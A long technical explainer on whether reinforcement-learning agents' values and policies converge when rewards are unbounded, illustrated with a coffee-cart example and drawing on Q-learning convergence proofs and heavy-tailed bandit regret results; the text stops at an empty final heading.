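# Do reinforcement learning agents converge to a fixed policy when reward is unbounded?

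## What it means for an agent to converge, and how a reward can be unbounded

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a high numerical reward. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Whether it ever stops changing matters in practice because test results describe the agent only as it was when tested, and many arguments about AI safety assume that a system's behaviour has settled by the time people use it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) remark in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* that an agent that eventually converges is in many cases one that stops learning. Both "converge" and "unbounded reward" have several meanings, and whether agents converge may depend on which meanings are used.

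### A coffee cart

A self-driving coffee cart can trade in two places, the station and the market. Each day it either stays where it is and sells coffee or drives to the other place and sells nothing. The average daily profit from selling coffee is 10 euros at the station and 12 at the market. The control program is the agent, and the town, including its customers and weather, is the environment. The state is the cart's location in the morning, the actions are staying and moving, and the reward is the day's profit. Because the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

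A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, staying at the market forever is worth 12 + 10.8 + 9.72 + … = 120. At the station, staying forever is worth 100 and moving to the market is worth 0.9 × 120 = 108, so the best policy moves. With γ = 0.5, the market is worth only 24. Moving there from the station is then worth 12 and staying is worth 20, so the best policy stays.

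The agent does not know these averages at the start. One common algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each state. After every step, it shifts the estimate for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The estimates improve only for actions the agent tries, so it must sometimes explore by taking an action that does not look best. An ε-greedy agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, which is the one with the highest estimate.

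An agent gives up some reward when it explores, and regret measures how much. Suppose the cart could open in either place each morning without the drive. The problem would then have only one state, which makes it a bandit, named after the slot machine, and each action is called an "arm". Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, define regret after n rounds as n times the mean reward of the best arm, minus the sum of the expected means of the arms the agent chose. A cart that spent 30 of its first 100 days at the station has a regret of 60 euros.

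### Four things that can settle

A sequence of random quantities converges to a limit if, with probability one, it eventually stays within any margin of the limit, however narrow. A learning agent produces at least four such sequences: its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network), its value estimates, its policy, and its performance (the average or discounted reward it can expect to earn). As Abel and colleagues note, people commonly call an agent converged when its learning curve levels off, but that describes only its performance. Rawat (2026) also warns, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, that reinforcement learning algorithms can converge to suboptimal policies with no diagnostic sign of it.

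One of the four can converge while another does not. If the cart's discount factor is 5/6, then at the station, staying for ever and moving to the market are both worth exactly 60. The agent's two estimates approach 60, but each day's noise shifts one of them, and the greedy action is whichever has the higher estimate. That action can keep changing for ever, even as the gap between the estimates shrinks towards zero. The value estimates then converge, and so does performance, since either choice is worth 60, but the policy does not.

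A policy can also converge while its parameters grow without bound. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, often with one parameter per action and a softmax function that turns the parameters into probabilities. For the bandit version of the cart, the probability of choosing the market is p = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the market's parameter minus the station's. This gives 0.993 at d = 5 and 0.99995 at d = 10, but no finite d gives 1. The gradient formula in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) reduces here to 2p(1 − p), where 2 is the difference in mean profit. The gradient shrinks as p approaches 1 but never reaches zero, so exact gradient ascent increases d without bound, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. In general, according to the same paper, a softmax policy attains the deterministic optimum only "by sending the parameters to infinity". According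 to *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), the training objective has no stationary point outside degenerate cases. Adding a small penalty on near-certain choices creates one, and the resulting policy always keeps some chance of choosing the worse action.

Using definitions made for agents with finite memory, Abel and colleagues prove that once an agent's policy is fixed in a bandit or an MDP, its performance has settled too. In more general environments, they show that either the policy or the performance can settle first.

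### Convergence without stopping

A policy can keep changing forever and still converge, just as the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … converges to zero without reaching it. Stopping is a stronger condition, which requires that the policy not change at all after some finite time. A bandit agent that eventually pulls a single arm forever, which is one intuitive picture of convergence, has stopped. Tabular Q-learning is the textbook example of a convergent algorithm, but Abel and colleagues think that in many stochastic environments it is unlikely to become equivalent to a fixed policy at any finite time.

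Exploration shows how wide the gap can be. Let the cart explore on day t with probability 1/t, by an independent draw each day. The expected number of exploratory days in the first million is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14. By day one million million it is about 28. Exploration becomes extremely rare, but it does not end. The chance of passing from day T to day 2T with no exploration is

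T/(T+1) × (T+1)/(T+2) × … × (2T−1)/2T,

in which everything cancels except T/2T, or one half. Each doubling of the cart's age is therefore a fresh coin toss, with exploration on heads. There are infinitely many doublings, and the probability that every toss from some point on comes up tails is zero. An inspector who watched the cart from day one million to day two million would have an even chance of seeing no exploration whatever, with infinitely many exploratory days still to come.

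If the probability of exploring on day t is instead 1/t², the expected number of exploratory days over all time is about 1.6. The chance of any exploration after day T is 1/(T+1), which is below one in a thousand from day 1,000. With probability one there is a last exploratory day, but the policy itself never stops changing, because 1/t² keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Once exploration has stopped, the cart may never correct a low estimate of the market if its few visits there fell on rainy days.

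The two schedules differ in whether their daily probabilities add up to infinity. A real agent's draws are not independent, because today's action changes the estimates that shape tomorrow's, so Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) needed an extended form of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the standard result on such sums, in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. They show that an agent can explore with probability c/n(s), where n(s) counts its visits to state s and c lies between 0 and 1, and so try every action infinitely often in every state while becoming greedy in the limit. They call this property GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It remains the usual condition in recent overviews such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which gives ε-greedy exploration with a vanishing ε as its example.

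Many agents keep ε constant instead. They can still adapt, but their actions never become optimal in the ordinary sense, and the constant exploration can even change which action is best. In a three-state example with γ = 0.9, Singh and colleagues find that the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9 when the agent never explores. If half of all actions are exploratory, the second is worth 58.8 and the first 58.6, because the first leads to a state where a random step is harmful. They prove that if an agent learns the value of its own exploring behaviour, its value estimates still converge to those of the best policy available with that much exploration. The policy can then be a fixed set of probabilities, while the actions drawn from it vary for ever. The proof needs a learning rate that falls to zero, so in the limit the agent keeps exploring but can learn nothing from what it finds,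 which Singh and colleagues call "somewhat self-contradictory".

### Five senses of unbounded reward

Reward can lack an upper limit in at least five ways, and whether an agent settles differs from one to the next.

The mildest case is *unlimited noise around a finite mean*. If the cart's daily profit at the market follows a normal distribution with mean 12 and standard deviation 3, profit has no upper limit, but it exceeds 30 on only about one day in a billion, and the average over many days still settles. In *Convergence of Q-value in case of Gaussian rewards*, Miyamoto, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) replace the common assumption of a maximum reward with a finite mean square and argue that the Q-values still converge. Their proof is rough (the update rule as printed omits the discount factor), but the conclusion does not depend on it, because a result by Singh and colleagues twenty years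 earlier required only that the reward have finite variance.

*Heavy tails* are harder, above all when the variance is infinite. Suppose the cart also takes catering orders, and the chance that an order exceeds x euros is 1/x^1.5 for every x above 1. The mean is 3 euros, but one order in a thousand exceeds 100 euros, one in a million exceeds 10,000, and the variance is infinite. A single huge order can distort an ordinary average for years, so Bubeck and colleagues use more robust estimates. For example, they split the data into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. If the variance is finite, regret then grows as (log n)/Δ for an arm whose mean is Δ below the best, the same order as with bounded rewards. If only moments up to order 1 + ε are finite (ε here describes the tail, not exploration), regret still grows logarithmically in n, but 1/Δ becomes 1/Δ^(1/ε). For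 the catering orders ε is just under 1/2, so with Δ = 0.1 the factor rises from 10 to about 100. Bubeck and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that this deterioration is unavoidable.

Those guarantees assume that the agent is given figures for how heavy the tails are. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) explain that without these figures, a run of small rewards may come from a poor arm or from one "whose favorable rewards have not yet appeared". They recover logarithmic regret if the part of the best arm's mean that comes from rare events not yet seen is at most a constant multiple of the spread in the rest of its rewards, and if the agent is given the constants of that condition. They prove that without those constants, no strategy achieves logarithmic regret in every case that meets the condition.

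A reward may also be *bounded by a limit that the agent does not know*. If a stranded train brings the cart 5,000 euros at the station one morning in a thousand, the station's true mean is about 15, which beats the market, but the chance of 200 days there without a stranded train is 82 per cent. An agent that knew the limit could calculate how many such days would rule out, at any chosen level of confidence, a hidden prize that raised the mean by a given amount. Without the limit it cannot, because a larger and rarer prize could raise the mean as much and still fit the same record. The size of a known limit also matters. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that typical algorithms for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information before each choice, assume rewards between 0 and R and have regret that grows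 polynomially with R. The regret of the paper's own algorithm depends on R only logarithmically, which helps when the possible range is far larger than the variance.

*Average rewards that grow without limit across states or actions* cause a different problem, even without noise. Suppose the cart becomes a fleet of unlimited size, and each cart earns 12 euros a day. Every state has a finite average reward, but no single number bounds them all. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value stays finite if the fleet grows by one cart a day. If the fleet doubles daily, each term of the discounted sum is 1.8 times the one before, so the value is infinite. Growth across actions can be worse, because an agent that can name any whole number and receives that number as its reward has no best action to converge to. These problems can't occur when there are finitely many states and actions and the average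 reward for each action in each state is finite.

Economists often face such problems and have partial remedies. Proofs of convergence usually rely on the Bellman operator, which updates a whole set of value estimates by looking one step ahead. With bounded reward and a discount factor below 1, each application shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates by a fixed proportion. With unbounded reward, that distance can be infinite, so shrinking it by a proportion is meaningless. *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (2023) describes the usual remedy, dividing each state's value by a weight before measuring distance. For the fleet, the weight would grow with the number of carts. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* (2019) converts some unbounded problems into bounded ones by changing the Bellman equation itself.

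Lastly, *undiscounted totals can grow forever* even when every reward is small. The cart's lifetime profit eventually passes any finite amount whether it earns 12 euros a day at the market or 10 at the station, so infinite totals cannot rank the market above the station. The usual treatment compares long-run averages per step, and Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar study Q-learning for that criterion, with costs in place of rewards. The average is finite, but it ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time. A cart that spends its first million days at the station and then moves to the market for good has the same long-run average, 12 euros a day, as one that moves on the first morning.

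## The view that agents converge: the theorems and their conditions

Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning go back more than thirty years, and most of them still hold when rewards have no upper limit, as long as average rewards are finite and the noise around those averages cancels out over time. The case for convergence is strongest for agents like the coffee cart, which has few states and actions and keeps a separate estimate for each combination.

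### The conditions for Q-learning

Write Q(s, a) for the cart's estimate of the value of action a in state s. Suppose the cart takes that action, receives reward r and is in state s′ the next morning. Q-learning then replaces Q(s, a) with

(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum runs over all actions b, and the step size α lies between 0 and 1. All other estimates stay as they were. For example, let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, and let the estimate for staying at the market be 100, the highest there. If the cart stays and earns 15 euros, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (15 + 90) = 100.5.

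Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, prove that with probability one every estimate converges to the true optimal value Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. For the cart, these values are 120 for staying at the market and 97.2 for leaving it. At the station they are 108 for moving and 107.2 for staying one more day. The theorem covers a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 and an agent that stores its estimates in a table. It has three further conditions:

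- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- No reward exceeds some constant R in size.
- For each action in each state, the step sizes satisfy α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞, where α_k is the step size at the k-th try.

The step sizes have to be large enough in total to undo a bad initial guess. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the share of the initial guess that remains in the estimate is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which falls towards one half but never below it, however long the cart learns. The steps must also shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. If the market's daily profit has a standard deviation of 3 euros and the step stays at 0.1, the estimate of the average profit will keep fluctuating around 12 euros, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, and in a bandit they make the estimate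 an ordinary average of the rewards and the initial guess.

Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every action in every state infinitely many times may be a strong requirement, but they say no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. The tries need not form one continuous history, so the cart's owner may tow it back to the station every night.

### Why the estimates settle

An agent that knew all the averages could compute the optimal values by applying the Bellman operator T again and again. Applied to a table of estimates Q, it gives

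(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, b)],

where R(s, a) is the average reward and E is the expectation over the next state s′. Each application multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. If the cart starts with zeros everywhere, its largest error is 120, and this falls to 108, then 97.2, and below 1 euro after 46 applications.

The learning cart can't apply T, because it sees only one day's reward and one next state at a time. Its estimate from that sample equals the correct entry of TQ plus noise that averages zero. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) bases his proof on this split and tracks the accumulated noise W separately, through the update W ← (1 − α)W + αw, where w is the latest noise. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, W is the average of all the noise so far. If the noise terms are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the variance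 of W after k tries is σ²/k. Under the general step-size conditions, W still goes to zero with probability one, as long as the variance of the individual noise terms stays bounded.

Suppose that from some day on, every error in the table is at most D. Without noise, further updates would bring every error down towards 0.9D or less. With noise, W eventually stays below, say, 4.5 per cent of D, and after that all errors eventually fall below 0.99D and stay there. The same argument then applies with 0.99D in place of D, and so on, so the errors shrink to zero. Each round ends after a finite time because every estimate receives infinitely many updates whose step sizes add up to infinity, but the argument gives no upper bound on that time.

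### What replaces the limit on reward

The original proof by Watkins and Dayan instead uses an imaginary card game, and it uses the limit R directly. Each card records one day's state, action, reward and next state, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To play "stay" at the market, the player discards cards from the top until one records staying at the market, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that day's step size. On tails, the player discards this card too and keeps searching. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state it records, with only the older cards left. When the stack runs out, the game ends and the player receives the initial estimate.

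The best expected score with a stack of n cards equals the Q-learning estimate after n days. As the stack grows, the game resembles the real town more closely, so its optimal values approach the real ones. Watkins and Dayan use the reward bound R twice. First, it lets them cut the game off after s moves, because everything later is worth at most γˢR/(1 − γ). Second, it limits the error to 2sR/(1 − γ) in the unlikely case that the player sinks within s moves to the oldest cards, where a few untypical days may dominate. For the cut-off in the real town, a bound on the average rewards would be enough, and a finite set of averages always has one. But the cards carry the rewards that the cart actually received, so the proof bounds those.

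Tsitsiklis replaces the limit on rewards with the condition that the reward for each action in each state has finite variance. The noise includes uncertainty about the next state's value, so its variance grows with the estimates. Large estimates could in principle produce large noise, and so still larger estimates. He therefore measures the noise relative to a reference level, which he raises whenever the estimates outgrow it. Relative to this level, the noise has bounded variance and averages out. The contraction then keeps the estimates from outgrowing the level again, so they stay bounded and the argument about shrinking errors applies.

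Tsitsiklis's theorem also lets the agent choose its next action based on past experience, as any ε-greedy agent does. He reports that Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh were developing similar proofs at the same time. Miyamoto and colleagues mistakenly list his paper among those that assume bounded rewards. His theorem already covered their Gaussian case.

Convergence to the correct values also depends on the agent observing the correct rewards. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, consider an adversary who alters a small share of the observations. In one example, going left earns 1 and going right earns −1. If the adversary replaces one observation in a hundred with −199 for left and +199 for right, the average reward becomes −1 for left and +1 for right. Q-learning still converges with probability one, but to values under which going right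 is better. If genuine rewards had a known limit, the agent could easily defend itself by discarding implausible ones. Without such a limit, Maity and Mitra's algorithm keeps the full history of rewards for each action in each state and averages it after moving extreme values closer to the rest. The algorithm tolerates corruption of up to one observation in sixteen, with a remaining error proportional to the square root of the corrupted share. Genuine rewards need only have finite variance, but the designer must supply limits on their averages and variances.

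### Rewards with infinite variance

The catering orders from the previous section have infinite variance, so Tsitsiklis's theorem doesn't apply to them. But the strong law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, so the ordinary average of independent orders still converges to their mean of 3 euros with probability one, although slowly.

In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) test temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of a fixed policy without trying to improve it. Their test problem has 64 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and noise with a slightly heavier tail than the catering orders. The error of ordinary TD learning did not vanish and sometimes grew, even with a small learning rate and averaging over time. One simulation of finite length can't establish that ordinary TD learning never converges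 on such problems, but it shows that the usual precautions may not help within a practical time.

Their remedy is to ignore any update larger than a threshold, and to raise the threshold as learning goes on. Ignoring large updates biases the estimates, since some large rewards are genuine, but the bias disappears as the threshold rises. If rewards have finite moments up to order 1 + p, with p between 0 and 1, the bound on the mean squared error after T steps shrinks as 1/T^(p/(1+p)). With finite variance, p is 1, and making the bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data. For the catering orders, p is just under 1/2, and it takes about 1,000 times as much. Cayci and Eryilmaz extend the method to an actor-critic algorithm, which also improves the policy, and prove that, under further assumptions, it can come arbitrarily close to the best performance. They still assume, as in the bounded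 case, that average rewards lie between −1 and 1.

Another approach makes the size of a surprise irrelevant. Quantile temporal-difference learning estimates several quantiles of the discounted total reward instead of its mean. A quantile at level τ is a value that the total falls below with probability τ. After each step, the algorithm changes its estimate of that quantile by the step size α times τ minus the share of its current predictions that fall below the estimate. An order of 40,000 euros moves an estimate of 3 euros no further than an order of 4 euros would, and no update exceeds α. Rowland, Munos and colleagues prove in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) that for a fixed policy the estimates converge with probability one even if rewards have only a finite mean. There may be several possible limits, depending on the reward distributions.

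The drawback is that quantiles can differ from the mean. Half of all catering orders are below 1.59 euros, so a cart that compared medians would choose a flat fee of 2 euros over an order worth 3 euros on average. Using more quantiles reduces the error only gradually. The average of ten evenly spaced quantiles (at 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on) is about 2.33 euros, so a cart that relied on it would still choose a flat fee of 2.50 euros. Its estimates would have converged, and its policy might have too, but not to the policy that earns the most.

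Rewards can also grow in magnitude with the state, as when each customer queueing at the cart adds a penalty. Haque and Maguluri (2024) analyse such problems in *Stochastic Approximation with Unbounded Markovian Noise*, for TD learning with long-run average reward. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the expected squared error after k steps falls as 1/k. With a constant step size, it falls quickly at first and then stays within a range proportional to the step size. The system must be stable, meaning that the queue can reach any length but must not tend to grow for ever. The algorithm also keeps its parameters within a fixed distance of zero, and the designer must set that distance large enough to include the right answer. The policy is fixed throughout, so the result concerns how well the agent evaluates that policy and does not establish whether a policy that changes with learning would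 converge. The paper's Q-learning result is for finitely many states.

### From values to a policy

Q-learning's estimates converge even if the cart chooses its actions at random forever, because each update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, whichever one the cart then takes. The policy converges only under further conditions.

The greedy action settles first, provided there is no tie. At the station, moving is worth 108 and staying one more day is worth 107.2. Once both estimates stay within 0.4 of these values, moving always has the higher estimate. The cart's policy also includes exploration, which has to fade without ending, as under the GLIE schedules of Singh and colleagues. The probability that the cart moves from the station to the market then approaches 1, and its policy converges to the optimal one, though it never stops changing.

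Exploration matters even more for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next instead of the estimate for the best action. Suppose the cart acts at random with a constant probability of 0.2. Even when its policy is to stay at the market, it drives away one day in ten. Under the best policy that accounts for such mistakes, staying at the station is worth 96.2 and moving is worth 92.0, so SARSA learns to stay. Its estimates approach the values of a cart that makes no such mistakes only if exploration fades. Singh and colleagues prove that under GLIE the estimates do approach these values and the policy becomes optimal. Miyamoto and colleagues also state a convergence theorem for SARSA with unbounded rewards, but they do not require exploration to fade. The theorem is false as stated, because the cart with constant exploration is a counterexample.

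A user can't tell from these results when the policy will be close to its limit. For clean, bounded rewards, with every action in every state sampled in each round, Maity and Mitra give an error bound that falls roughly as 1/√T after T rounds but grows with the discount factor as 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this bound about 316 times larger, and it would take roughly 100,000 times as many rounds to offset that. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but an agent that converges in theory may still be far from its limit when testing ends.

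### When no optimal policy exists

Maity and Mitra allow individual rewards to be unbounded but place a single bound on all the average rewards, because values could otherwise be infinite, as with the fleet that doubles daily. This bound is a substantive assumption when there are infinitely many states. Dropping it can then leave an agent with nothing to converge to, even if all values are finite and there is no noise.

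Suppose the cart's owner offers it a single payout. On each day n = 1, 2, 3, … the cart may cash in, which ends the game, or wait, which pays nothing. Cashing in on day n pays

(1/0.9ⁿ) × (1 − 1/(n + 1)).

A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies a payout on day n by 0.9ⁿ, so a payout of (1 − 1/(n + 1))/0.9ⁿ that day is worth 1 − 1/(n + 1) at the start.

| Day of cashing in | Payout in euros | Value at the start |
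|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2.32 | 0.9 |
| 99 | about 33,500 | 0.99 |
| never | 0 | 0 |

The cart can always earn more by waiting one more day, but it earns nothing if it waits forever. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Policies can earn amounts arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it, so there is no optimal policy.

A cart that acts greedily on correct value estimates gets the worst possible result. The correct value on day n, in that day's money, is 1/0.9ⁿ. The cart can get as close as it wants to this value by waiting long enough. These values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. Cashing in on day n pays slightly less than 1/0.9ⁿ, so the greedy action on every day is to wait, and the cart never cashes in. Likewise, if the cart kept improving its plan by postponing the day it cashes in, the planned action for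 each day would eventually become "wait", so its policies would converge to "always wait". The value of its successive plans would rise towards 1, but the policy they converge to is worth 0.

A limit on the payout removes the problem. If the owner paid at most 1,000 euros, the best day would be day 65, since after that discounting would reduce the payout's value by more than further waiting could add. To work this out in advance, the cart would have to know the limit. The next section examines the drawbacks of not knowing it.

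An optimal policy may also exist even if rewards are unbounded, provided they grow slowly enough. *Dynamic Optimal Choice When Rewards are Unbounded Below* gives sufficient conditions in terms of a weight κ(x) ≥ 1 for each state x. The best immediate reward in x must be at most a constant times κ(x), and the expected weight of the next state must be at most a constant g times κ(x), where γg < 1. The weights may therefore grow, but more slowly than discounting shrinks them. The expected best reward on the next step must also be bounded below. Under these conditions, each application of a modified Bellman operator shrinks the weighted error to at most γg times its previous size. If a greedy policy exists for each value function that arises in this iteration, an optimal policy exists too.

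The payout narrowly fails this test. In the long run it grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.111, per day, so the weights would have to grow at least as fast, but g must be smaller than 1/0.9. If 1.1ⁿ replaced 1/0.9ⁿ in the payout, the weights κ = 1.1ⁿ would satisfy the conditions, with γg = 0.99. An optimum would then exist, and cashing in on day 9 or day 10 would be equally good, with a value of about 0.82. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A payout of (1/0.9ⁿ)/(n + 1) also fails them, yet an optimum exists, because its value at the start is 1/(n + 1), which falls as n grows, so the cart should cash in on the first day.

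Weighted norms guarantee that an agent can find an optimum if it already knows the rewards and can compute with them. A learning agent must find that optimum from experience. In a single run of the payout game each day comes only once, so the agent can't try every action in every state infinitely often. With infinitely many states, it also has to generalise from the states it has seen to those it hasn't, which a table with separate entries can't do. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that Q-learning may not converge correctly when it stores its estimates in anything other than a table.

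## The view that exploration never ends when the largest possible reward is unknown

The convergence theorems for Q-learning require an agent to try every action infinitely often, but they set no minimum rate. Bandit problems allow a more precise answer because each choice affects only that round's reward, and regret adds up the reward lost each time the agent tries an inferior option. How much an agent has to explore depends more on what it knows about the upper limit on rewards than on whether that limit exists.

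### Exploration within a known range

A good learner never stops exploring, even when rewards are bounded, though people often assume that it will at some point have enough evidence to stop. For example, an agent might choose between two slot machines. One pays 1 euro with probability 0.4, the other pays 1 euro with probability 0.6, and otherwise they pay nothing. The agent knows that no play can pay more than 1 euro.

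Suppose the agent has played the worse machine n times and won about 40 per cent of plays. A machine with a true mean just above 0.6 could have produced the same record by bad luck, with a probability of about e^(−0.081n). The number 0.081 is the KL divergence between the two machines' payouts, which measures how quickly plays of one machine distinguish it from the other. An agent that stopped playing the machine after a fixed number of plays would run a fixed risk of a loss proportional to the number of rounds, T. To keep the expected loss low, e^(−0.081n) has to shrink about as fast as 1/T, so n has to grow as ln T/0.081, or 12.3 ln T. This is about 170 plays in the first million rounds and 28 more by round ten million.

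Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, state the general rule that an algorithm with the lowest possible regret chooses an inferior option about (ln T)/K times in T rounds. K is the smallest KL divergence from that option's rewards to any distribution that the agent considers possible and whose mean is at least as high as the best option's. If the agent knows the range of rewards, K is infinite only when the best option gives the maximum reward every time, since nothing could then beat it. Otherwise K is finite, and the algorithm never stops trying the inferior option.

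An agent can keep exploring without a schedule by using the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which plays the machine with the higher score. Each machine's score is its average payout so far plus a margin of √(2 ln t/n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times that machine has been played. While a machine is not played, n stays the same and ln t keeps growing, so its score eventually overtakes the other's. For the worse machine, this happens whenever its plays fall below about 50 ln t, which is 690 at round one million. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives one short proof for many rules of this type. Over T rounds, they choose an option whose mean payout is Δ below the best at most C(ln T)/Δ² times, where C is a constant.

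Continued testing also lets an agent recover from an unlucky start. The better machine loses its first ten plays in about one run in 9,500, and an agent that explores at the minimum rate would then not return to it until about round 165. Each further loss makes the streak 2.5 times less likely but the wait 1.67 times longer. The probability of waiting more than x rounds therefore falls only as a power of x, roughly x^(−1.8). Panda and Agrawal study this kind of risk and call optimal algorithms fragile because these algorithms explore just enough to keep expected regret low.

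### An inferior option that may hide a jackpot

Hadiji and Stoltz (2020) prove in *Adaptation to the Range in K-Armed Bandits* that if an agent knows payouts have an upper limit but not what it is, its regret must grow faster than ln T in every problem with at least one inferior option. This holds for every strategy whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in all bounded problems.

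Their proof changes the worse option. For example, the worse machine could pay as before, except that each play has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 400.4 euros. Its mean payout would then be 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 400.4 = 0.8, making it the better machine. Until the first jackpot, its record looks the same as the unaltered machine's. The chance of having seen no jackpot is still 37 per cent after 1,000 plays, and falls to 1 per cent only after about 4,600.

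In general, if the inferior option has mean μ and falls short of the best by Δ, the altered version pays μ + 2Δ/p with probability p, which raises its mean by 2Δ however small p is. With p at one in a million, the jackpot is 400,000.4 euros, the mean is again 0.8, and the agent needs 4.6 million plays to be 99 per cent sure of seeing the jackpot. The KL divergence between the ordinary and the altered option is ln(1/(1 − p)), or roughly p. Since p can be arbitrarily small, K in the rule above is zero, and no multiple of ln T is enough.

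A known limit prevents this by ruling out the largest jackpots, which are also the rarest ones that matter. A higher limit helps less. The figures below come from applying the same rule to the two ordinary machines, which pay at most 1 euro in every row.

| Largest payout the agent considers possible | Plays of the worse machine, as a multiple of ln T | Plays in a million rounds, approximately |
|---|---|---|
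| 1 euro | 12.3 | 170 |
| 10 euros | 51 | 700 |
| 100 euros | 500 | 6,900 |
| 1,000 euros | 5,000 | 69,000 |
| no known limit | no finite multiple | |

An unknown lower limit on reward does not cause this difficulty. The agent does not need to test inferior options for rare disasters, because a disaster would only make them worse, and it will discover any in its favoured option by using it. Accordingly, Hadiji and Stoltz find that the impossibility remains if the agent knows only the lower limit, whereas existing algorithms achieve regret of order ln T if it knows only the upper limit. This argument depends on the agent being able to survive the disaster and choose differently afterwards, which is not possible in every environment.

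### The price of a worst-case guarantee

The ln T rate describes how regret grows with T on a single problem, where the gaps between the options are fixed. A designer may also want a bound on regret for the worst problem at a given T. In that problem the gaps are near 1/√T, too small to detect reliably in T rounds, and the total regret is about √T. If the agent knows the range of rewards, UCB achieves regret of order ln T on each fixed problem and, apart from a logarithmic factor, √T in the worst case.

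Without a known upper limit, an agent can't have both. Let F(T) be the worst-case regret divided by the width of the range, which the agent doesn't know. Hadiji and Stoltz show that the regret on every fixed problem must then be at least of order T/F(T). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Add a jackpot to an inferior option, as above. The altered option is now the best by Δ, and the range is about 2Δ/p wide, so the guarantee allows a regret of up to 2ΔF(T)/p.
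2. Set p = 8F(T)/T. The allowance becomes ΔT/4, so in the altered problem the agent has to choose this option in at least three quarters of all rounds. In the original problem it may choose it only rarely.
3. The agent can't tell the two problems apart before it sees a jackpot, which takes about 1/p = T/(8F(T)) tries. It must therefore make a similar number of tries in the original problem, where each one costs Δ.

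The exact calculation gives a long-run regret of at least T/(16F(T)) times the sum of the gaps. The best possible F(T) is of order √T, which makes T/F(T) of order √T too. If F(T) were exactly √T, the agent would have to play the worse machine about 62,500 times in a trillion rounds. An agent that knew the reward limit of 1 euro would need to play it about 340 times.

Hadiji and Stoltz also provide an algorithm, AHB, that matches this trade-off apart from constants and a factor that depends on the number of options. The designer chooses a number α, with 1/2 ≤ α < 1. Worst-case regret grows as T^α, and regret on a fixed problem grows as T^(1−α). A designer who cares only about fixed problems can bring regret closer to ln T by using UCB with a margin that grows slightly faster than usual, but loses any finite-time guarantee.

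### Unlimited rewards with a known moment

Rewards with no upper limit can require less exploration than bounded rewards with an unknown limit. As the first section described, Bubeck and colleagues achieve logarithmic regret with heavy-tailed rewards if the agent has a bound on their mean square, or on a moment of some lower order 1 + ε with ε > 0. The bound helps because it limits how rare a jackpot can be and still change which machine is best. For example, an agent that knows that no machine's mean square exceeds 10 can rule out the machine that pays 400.4 euros without playing it, because that machine's mean square is about 161. A jackpot could still lift the worse machine's mean above 0.6, but only if it came at least once in about 240 plays, and the agent can test for that. The tests still never end, because the margin in this strategy also contains ln t.

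*Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) extends such results to linear bandits, where trying one option can give information about others. An option's mean reward is a weighted sum of its d features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Given a bound on the noise's moment of order 1 + ε, the paper's algorithm has worst-case regret that grows as T^(1/(1+ε)), the same power of T as when each option has to be learned separately. When the variance is infinite, the algorithm's regret also grows more slowly with d than that of earlier algorithms.

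### When the assumed bound is wrong

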